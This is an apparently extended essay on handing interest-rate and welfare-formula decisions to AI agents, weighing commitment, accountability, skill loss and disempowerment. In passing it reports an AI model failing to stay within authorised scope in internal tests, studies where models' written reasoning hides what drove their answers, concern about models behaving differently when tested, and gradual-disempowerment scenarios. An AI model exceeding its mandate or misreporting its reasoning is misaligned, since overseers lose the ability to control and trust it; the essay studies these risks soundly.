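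He and colleagues acknowledge that newer models may behave more as people expect. They think people's tendency to expect a model to choose as they would themselves will last longer, because people with different tastes cannot all be right about the same model.

Their theory implies, oddly, that a better-aligned AI can leave people worse off. Suppose you lose 3, in time and mistakes, when you make a decision yourself. When you delegate it, you lose the square of the distance between the AI's choice and yours, but you believe that distance is half what it is. If the true distance is 4, you would lose 16 by delegating but expect to lose 4, so you decide for yourself and lose 3. Now the developer improves the AI and the distance falls to 2. You expect to lose 1 by delegating, so you delegate and lose 4.

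The same mistake would weaken Rogoff's remedy, though He and colleagues do not discuss monetary policy. If employers and workers understood that an AI agent in the earlier example put Rogoff's weight of 0.3 on output, they would expect 0.6 per cent inflation and get it. If they assumed that it weighed output as they do, they would expect 2 per cent, but the agent would deliver about 0.9 per cent and output would fall about 1.1 per cent below its natural rate. People would learn the agent's actual weight from the published inflation figures, as they do with an unfamiliar governor, but they would have lost jobs in the meantime.

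### When a misaligned agent is worth having

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask how far an agent's values can differ from its principal's before delegation stops being worthwhile. In their account, whether delegation is worthwhile depends on the agent's accuracy, its values and its reach (the options and situations open to it).

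They illustrate accuracy with a bet on which of two states is true. A correct choice wins 1 and a wrong one loses 1. You think the states are equally likely, so you expect to gain nothing by choosing yourself. Whichever state is true, the agent thinks it more likely, giving it a probability of 80 per cent in one case and 90 per cent in the other. The agent therefore always chooses correctly, and you expect to gain 1 by delegating. If the agent's different values reduced that gain by 0.5 each time, you would still gain 0.5.

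This reasoning holds for a particular kind of decision. Herrmann and colleagues prove that someone willing to delegate every possible decision needs an agent with nearly the same values. Once that person knew the agent's beliefs and values, they would have to agree with its ranking of any two actions. Few real agents could meet that standard. Greater capability can count for or against delegation, since a more capable system has options that people lack but may also get into situations they would have avoided, such as high-stakes automated negotiations.

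Rogoff's banker fails the test for unlimited delegation, because once wages are fixed the government would prefer more inflation than the banker chooses. Yet the government gains from the banker's different values, because employers and workers adjust to them before the banker acts. Herrmann and colleagues, by contrast, treat different values as a drawback that better judgment may outweigh. A government that wants an AI system for its accuracy should therefore look for values close to its own. If it wants commitment, it should look for a particular difference in values and confine the system to the decision where that difference helps.

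### Staying within the mandate

An agent can have the intended objective and still exceed its powers. In September 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, and that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope during internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

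Rogoff's model does not cover this failure. His banker may want the wrong inflation rate, but inflation is the only thing he decides. A general-purpose AI agent told to keep inflation at 2 per cent might also sell bonds or send instructions to commercial banks without approval, if it had access to the central bank's systems. If the newspaper's account is right, OpenAI's tests caught the problem before the public release. But a central bank that used such a model would not want to depend on the developer alone to restrain it.

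Setting an interest rate requires much less freedom of action than most tasks people give to AI agents. The system could receive data and return one number, with no other access. This would prevent many unauthorised actions, but not a badly chosen rate. Danielsson gives the example of EURISKO, an AI program of the 1980s that won a naval wargame by sinking its own slowest ships so the rest of the fleet could manoeuvre better. This broke no rules. No human admiral would need to be told not to do it, and nobody can write down every such prohibition in advance.

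A central bank might instead keep the decision and use AI only for advice. Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann doubt that this makes much difference in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023). If the system presents a choice between a sensible policy and a disastrous one, officials who cannot follow its reasoning have to take the advice. A bank could guard against this by asking a separate team to work out alternatives, as Monnet proposed for the European Parliament.

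*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that central bankers can be independent and still answer to legislators because the gap in expertise between them is limited. Legislators with staff economists can see whether inflation is on target, judge the bank's explanation and replace its leaders. The paper predicts that these checks would fail together with an AI system far more capable than any person. Inflation is relatively easy to check, because statisticians outside the central bank can measure it however capable the agent is. But legislators could not tell from the figure whether another policy could have achieved the same inflation with fewer job losses.

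### Who can change the agent

McCallum objected that a government unable to keep a promise about inflation cannot keep one about its central banker either. Part of the reply was that dismissing a governor takes time and everyone notices. Changing an AI agent's instructions might take an afternoon, and outsiders might never hear of it. In Jensen's model, delegation achieves nothing if the government can change its terms without loss to itself.

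Delegating to an AI also involves the company that developed it. Danielsson describes how AI complicates financial regulation, where the regulator has to influence both the banks it supervises and the AI it uses. A developer could retrain the model, withdraw it or replace it with a cheaper one for business reasons unrelated to inflation. A government that wanted lower interest rates could also press the company, which might depend on it for contracts or permits. Fixed terms and protection from dismissal don't prevent this, because they protect officials, not suppliers. No source cited here works through this problem for a central bank, but the problem follows from McCallum's argument.

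Technical locks have a similar weakness. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) considers a device that modifies an agent to make it carry out a promised action, but notes that the user could shut the agent down.

A company can change a rule it has set for itself. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it removed that pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, February 2026). Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also thought that a single company could not put some of the strongest safeguards in place without wider cooperation.

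These may be good reasons, but they do not quite match Kydland and Prescott's account, in which a plan stops being best because people have relied on it. Here the problem was that rivals had made no such promise. The company that made the rule could also rewrite it, and since no outside body could hold it to the original, only the damage to its reputation deterred it. A pledge that depended from the start on what competitors did would have promised less and been easier to keep. A government should be equally wary of a developer's promise never to alter a model that sets interest rates.

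Someone who wants a different interest rate may be able to influence an AI agent's decision through public pressure, without changing the model. Kazinnik and Sinclair simulated a president who demanded a rate one percentage point lower. When only the chair was pressured, the other members outvoted the chair's proposal and the committee's rate hardly changed. When every member knew about a public campaign, the rate fell by about 0.1 percentage points, although the campaign contained no economic information. A public demand for a higher rate raised it by a similar amount. The agents were imitating human officials, so a system built for another purpose might respond differently. Still, an agent that reads the news can react to what politicians say in it, and blocking its access to the news may cause it to miss the start of a banking panic.

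Dependence creates the opposite problem. Danielsson and Uthemann expect the authorities to trust an AI system more as it does routine work well, until they cannot do without it and turning it off seems too dangerous. The public could then find it very hard to remove an agent that its developer can alter very easily, which is close to the reverse of what commitment requires.

A government that wanted commitment from an AI agent might publish the agent's instructions, lodge a copy of the model with a body that neither the government nor the developer controls, and let changes to the agent's objective take effect only after two years, as Kydland and Prescott proposed for changes to policy rules. It would still need a way to switch the agent off at once, because a dangerous fault could not wait two years for repair. If interest-rate decisions then passed to the finance minister, the minister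 could switch the agent off whenever a little more inflation looked attractive. The decisions would have to pass to people with long terms, protection from dismissal and enough practice to set rates the next morning, so the country would still need an independent central bank.

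## Applying the democratic tests to an AI agent

In a hypothetical case, a legislature gives an AI system authority for twenty years over the formula for a welfare benefit. A household with no earnings receives £200 a week, and the payment falls by 50p for every pound a household earns. Each year the system may change these numbers and decide how far savings count against a claim, and its new formula becomes law. There is no known example of such an arrangement.

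A legislature might choose such a long term to reassure people saving for retirement, who want to know whether their savings will later disqualify them from support. As in Chari's model of taxes on savings, a government that promised not to count savings could break its promise if it ran short of money after people had saved. A system that no minister can instruct might make the promise more believable. But the formula also sets how much poor people have to live on, and voters disagree about that far more than about inflation.

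### What the mandate leaves open

Under Tucker's conditions, the legislature should state the goal and make the major distributive choices itself. The obvious way to do this is to give the AI agent a numerical target, as Britain does with its central bank.

Suppose the law defines poverty as an income below £300 a week and gives the system an extra £20,000 a week to reduce it. The benefit goes to 2,000 households. Half have no earnings and live on £200. The other half earn £160 and receive £120, for a total of £280. Each change below costs £20,000 a week if nobody works more or less as a result.

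| Change to the formula | Income with no earnings | Income with £160 of earnings | Households in poverty | Total shortfall below £300 | Sum of squared shortfalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the first £40 of earnings | £200 | £300 | 1,000 | £100,000 | 10 million |
| Raise the basic payment to £210 | £210 | £290 | 2,000 | £100,000 | 8.2 million |
| Raise the basic payment to £220 and withdraw 62.5p per pound | £220 | £280 | 2,000 | £100,000 | 6.8 million |

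If the mandate is to minimise the number of poor households, the system will ignore the first £40 of earnings and give the poorest nothing. If it is to minimise the total shortfall, all the changes are equally good. If it is to minimise the sum of the squared shortfalls, which gives more weight to deep poverty, the system will raise the basic payment to £220, and working households will keep 37.5p of each extra pound they earn instead of 50p. So even if it doesn't realise it, the legislature makes the main distributive choice when it picks the measure.

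A narrow mandate would name the measure, the budget and the permitted range for the withdrawal rate. The system would still have useful work, such as predicting how many people will claim and how they will respond to a change.

General-purpose AI systems are built for more open-ended judgments. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. It weighs rules against judgment much as economists weigh rules against discretion. It generally favors judgment and reserves absolute prohibitions for a few extreme cases, such as helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties.

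Askell and colleagues favour rules where errors would be severe, where judgment may not be reliable enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would encourage manipulation. A benefits formula fits that description well, because a mistake can leave a family without money for food, and ministers, employers and claimants all have reasons to influence the result.

For requests that might do harm, the document lists fourteen values to weigh, in no particular order, including privacy, equal treatment, innovation and the protection of vulnerable groups. This list may suit a general-purpose assistant, but it doesn't say which households should get the £20,000. The document also acknowledges that some specialised models don't fully fit it, so a developer could build a narrower system for benefits.

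A legislature that leaves the mandate open may get priorities that it did not choose. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, asked Meta's Llama model to rank five groups with competing claims in eight business decisions. Before the training that turned the model into an assistant, it put shareholders first in 69 per cent of its rankings. Afterwards it did so in 28 per cent, and the share putting customers first rose from 8 to 42 per cent, though the rankings remained about as unequal as before. This is direct evidence that training changes priorities, but it comes from a small model and does not show how a model would rank benefit claimants.

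### Who answers for the formula

When the Bank of England raises interest rates, the public gets minutes, hearings and a governor who has to defend the decision. An AI system could provide a better record than minutes, because its operators could keep all the data it received and the exact version of the model, and claimants could use the published formula to work out what they were owed.

Explanations are harder to replace. A legislator who asked why the withdrawal rate had risen to 62.5p would get a fluent answer, but it might not give the real reason. Miles Turpin and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations did not mention the pattern. On questions designed to reveal social bias, the models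 gave stereotyped answers and justified them on other grounds, which is especially worrying for welfare decisions.

Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and examined cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1's did so in 39 per cent. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that written reasoning is more revealing when a task is too hard to do without it. Setting a benefits formula might be such a task. The models in these studies are now old and the percentages may be different for current ones, so a legislature would need fresh evidence before it relied on a system's account of its reasoning.

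Legislators could also check the system without asking for an explanation. Suppose they suspect that a newspaper campaign against claimants led the system to raise the withdrawal rate. They could have technicians remove the articles from its data, run the same model many times and see whether the rate still rises. Nobody can repeat a governor's decision this way. The test would show what affects the formula but not whether the formula is justified, so someone would still have to defend it in public.

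*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) argues that the usual ways of controlling an agent, which are incentives, monitoring and enforcement, may not work well on systems that make decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale. The legislature could name a minister to answer for the formula, but Park points out that the people responsible for a decision may not control the system behind it. He calls this "stacked delegation", because an organisation delegates to a system whose limits an outside company has already set.

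Both are arguments from legal and economic theory, and how strong they are depends on what the system does. Officials have months to study a formula if the system proposes only one a year, but Kolt's objection is much stronger if the system also decides millions of individual claims.

Human accountability has failed in this field too. From 2015 to 2019 an Australian scheme known as Robodebt spread people's yearly income evenly over every fortnight, then demanded money from those who seemed to have earned too much while claiming benefits. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in six months and was unemployed for the next six would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight. Although the calculation was simple arithmetic and ministers answered to Parliament throughout, it took years to stop the scheme. In 2020 the government agreed to repay about 720 million dollars.

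### Keeping the override but losing the ability to use it

If the minister may replace the system's formula at any time by public order, as some finance ministers may overrule their central banks, the minister has *formal authority*, the right to decide. In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished this from *real authority*, effective control over the decision, which tends to go to whoever has the information. Park applies the distinction to AI and argues that a system that proposes the options and describes the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers still sign every decision.

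To use the override well, the minister needs officials who can recognise a bad formula. Suppose that one proposal in ten is bad. At first, experienced officials object to 80 per cent of the bad proposals and 5 per cent of the good ones. When they object, they are right 64 per cent of the time, and the minister should listen. Ten years later, their successors, who have never designed a formula, object to 30 per cent of the bad proposals and 20 per cent of the good ones. When they object, they are right only 14 per cent of the time. A sensible minister would now ignore them, and the override would fall out of use without anyone repealing it.

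The numbers are invented, but there is some evidence that people lose skills they hand to AI. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people three times as they came to use AI more. Their confidence in solving difficult problems unaided fell from 90 to 72.7 per cent, and in checking the answers from 85.7 to 68.1 per cent. These figures measure confidence, not skill, and some of these people may have become more realistic about their abilities.

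Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues measured the performance of Polish doctors in a 2025 study. Before the doctors began using AI in colonoscopies, they found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients. Once they were used to AI, they found one in only 22.4 per cent of the colonoscopies they did without it. Other changes may explain part of the fall, and finding growths is very different from designing welfare policy, but measured performance is still better evidence than a survey of confidence.

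*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that people may become unable to judge the results of tasks they delegate, and that juniors may lose the routine work they learn from. It suggests that experts write out detailed reasons for their judgments, or consider in advance how a decision might fail. A benefits ministry that did this would be paying people to do work that the system could do more cheaply.

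A later government might prefer to keep the system and give it new priorities. Park tested how easily models change their recommendations. He wrote 20 business dilemmas, each with a cautious option and one that served the firm's interests. In one, a food company's contamination levels are legal but rising, and it can halt production or keep producing and monitor the levels. When a model usually preferred the cautious option, he added pressure from shareholders, competitors or a financial crisis and asked again, 50 times for each combination. The table shows how often the model's majority answer switched.

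| Model | Combinations in which the recommendation switched |
|---|---|
| Llama before assistant training | 20 of 30 |
| Llama after assistant training | 5 of 57 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 60 |

The totals differ because some models did not initially prefer the cautious option in every dilemma. Before its assistant training, Llama preferred it in only half of them.

Park also gives a formula for how far a model has to move. If it chooses the cautious option with probability p, bringing it to even odds takes a shift of at least

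½ ln[1/(4p(1 − p))]

in a standard measure of the distance between probabilities. The shift is 0.51 when p is 90 per cent and 1.61 when p is 99 per cent. Going from very reliable to almost perfectly reliable therefore makes a recommendation about three times as hard to reverse. In Park's account, the developer's training limits how large a shift the user's instructions can produce.

Park concludes that organisations cannot solve this problem with better prompts. But a government that wants commitment could welcome the same results, because a system that gives the same answer when a minister pleads a crisis is harder to corrupt. Park's appeals also pushed the models towards less safe or less honest choices, which they arguably should resist, and none of the appeals was a lawful change of mandate. The legislature needs a system that ignores a minister's pressure but follows an amended statute,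 and it would have to test for both.

### Whether the loss could become permanent

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of the whole state in this way, without any AI system seizing power. In their view, institutions serve people partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI takes over those roles, elections may continue but matter less. Politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass and what existing law means, and would need more AI to review the answers.

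Benefits are a particularly important case. A government funded mainly by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them productive and willing to cooperate. If it is funded by taxes on AI profits instead, and most citizens live on benefits, the citizens depend on the government far more than it depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue and can give their people less attention. The formula in the example would then set most voters' income, and those voters would have less economic power to resist a bad formula.

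*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar process inside institutions, which treat human judgment as a delay and bypass it. Each time they do, people become less able to contest the next decision.

These arguments are about what could happen rather than what has been observed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted AI progress, and points to one in which AI systems run society without people challenging them. The assumption that people would not challenge them looks especially doubtful for benefits, because people notice at once when their payments fall. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use AI in practice, adds that deferring to an AI system is disempowering only if it distorts people's view of reality or leads them to values that are not their own.

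*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines people as permanently disempowered only if they lose both their influence and any realistic means of recovering it. A twenty-year delegation does not meet that definition by itself, but it could come close if, in year twenty, nobody outside the developer knew how to write a benefits formula.

### Who writes and amends the system's values

Anthropic published the current version of Claude's constitution on 21 January 2026. Its authors work mainly at the company, and the credits also list several Claude models as contributors. No legislature voted on it. An earlier version was a list of separate principles, but *Claude's new constitution* explains that Anthropic now wants its models to understand why it asks them to behave as it does. Askell and colleagues expect the document to change again "in important ways". If the people and organisations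 instructing Claude disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes "get the final say", subject to the laws that bind the company.

Elster's objection that people in politics usually bind others rather than themselves applies strongly here, because a company would write the AI's values and benefit claimants would live with the results. Anthropic does attempt to bind itself in the document by instructing Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. But Anthropic can rewrite this text, just as it dropped its pledge to pause development.

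Publication makes criticism easier. Lawfare contrasts the constitution with system prompts, the standing instructions developers give their models, which can change quickly and which most laboratories keep private. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can debate written principles more easily than values a model learns from hired workers' ratings. Most voters would still find the text hard to read. Mor, Abend and colleagues note in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that it is 84 pages long and written primarily for Claude. A voter who read all of it and objected still could not vote against it.

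Anthropic has also asked the public what rules an AI system should follow. In the experiment described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), about 1,000 Americans proposed rules and voted on one another's proposals. Researchers selected statements based on the votes, grouped and rewrote them as principles, and trained a model on them, as *C3AI* (2025) summarises. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, this model performed as well as or better than the one trained on the company's own principles, which is evidence that public input need not make a model worse.

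A constitution based on statements from a sample of volunteers is weak evidence of an electorate's consent, because the volunteers cannot authorise anything on the electorate's behalf. *Collective Constitutional AI* acknowledges that the researchers made subjective decisions when they turned people's statements into principles. They also left the model to decide what to do when principles conflicted. When *C3AI* appeared, nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained on such a constitution follows any particular principle in it.

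A benefits system that left conflicts between principles to the model would have a serious gap. The public might vote by large majorities to help people in the greatest need and to make work pay. In the example, the first principle favours raising the basic payment to £220, and the second favours ignoring the first £40 of earnings. People would have approved both principles without being asked who should get the money. A better consultation would show them the options and the effect on each household, then leave the choice to legislators they can vote out.

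### Central bankers retire

On a nine-member committee with one vacancy a year, a newly elected government that stays in power can appoint a majority within five years. Over twenty years, every seat changes hands at least twice. An AI system with fixed values has no vacancies. If it served a twenty-year term, about a third of the voters at the end would have been too young to vote when it began, assuming everyone votes from 18 to 80 and all age groups are the same size. These younger voters could press for a new law, but they would not have the gradual influence that appointments give.

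Fixed values would also be hard to keep up to date over twenty years, which is about five times as long as ChatGPT has existed. A frozen model would keep applying its original assumptions about families and work, such as whether an unmarried partner's income should count against a claim. Updates would avoid this but could change the model's priorities without a vote. Park advises organisations to treat each update as a governance decision and repeat their tests. A later majority would therefore need the power both to change values that have stayed the same and to reject changes made by the developer.

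The effect is larger if many offices use the same system. Suppose 100 local offices interpret the rule about partners, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of getting it wrong. On average, five offices will make the mistake, and a lawyer can expose it by comparing them with the rest. If one system decides for all 100, the average is still five, but there is a 5 per cent chance that every office is wrong, leaving no correct one for comparison. Askell and colleagues give this kind of duplication as one reason Claude should be cautious about acting on its own judgment.

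A shared system also has advantages, because it treats identical claims alike and one correction fixes a problem everywhere. Its mistakes are most dangerous if the auditors and the appeal tribunal also rely on it, because they may then make the same mistakes they are supposed to catch. The legislature could require them to use a different developer's system or to work without one.

### Tests before appointment and an expiry date

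The legislature could test the system before appointing it, as it could with an AI agent that sets interest rates. It could run the system on thirty years of past data and see which formula it would have chosen in each recession. Legislators who saw it repeatedly give the poorest households nothing could change the mandate or reject the system. They could also keep some test cases secret so the developer could not prepare the system for them.

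Park offers some evidence that simple tests are useful. He took the 19 dilemmas in which the trained Llama model preferred the cautious option and grouped them by the strength of that preference. Under pressure, the model switched in two of the four dilemmas where its preference was weakest and in none of the nine where it was strongest. The numbers are small, but the model's initial answers gave a fair idea of whether it would switch under pressure.

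Past data cannot show what a system would do in circumstances with no precedent, such as AI putting much of the workforce out of a job. The system might also behave differently in use than in testing. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, but a legislature would have to check whether it does.

An expiry date would work like the twenty-year charters of the early American central banks, because the system's supporters would have to win a vote to keep it. That vote would offer a real choice only if the country had another way to set benefits the day after the system expires. The legislature could have officials set the formula for one region throughout the term, choosing a new region by lot every few years. Officials would stay in practice, and the public could compare their results with the system's. If the system was better, though,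 people in that region would get a worse formula.

A twenty-year appointment is probably too long in any case. It was meant mainly to reassure people saving for retirement, and the legislature could do that by protecting existing savings while leaving each new parliament free to change the rules for future saving. A later parliament might repeal that protection, but it could also repeal the law that appointed the AI system. The system could still forecast and propose changes within a narrow mandate, and an appointment lasting one parliament would be long enough for that.
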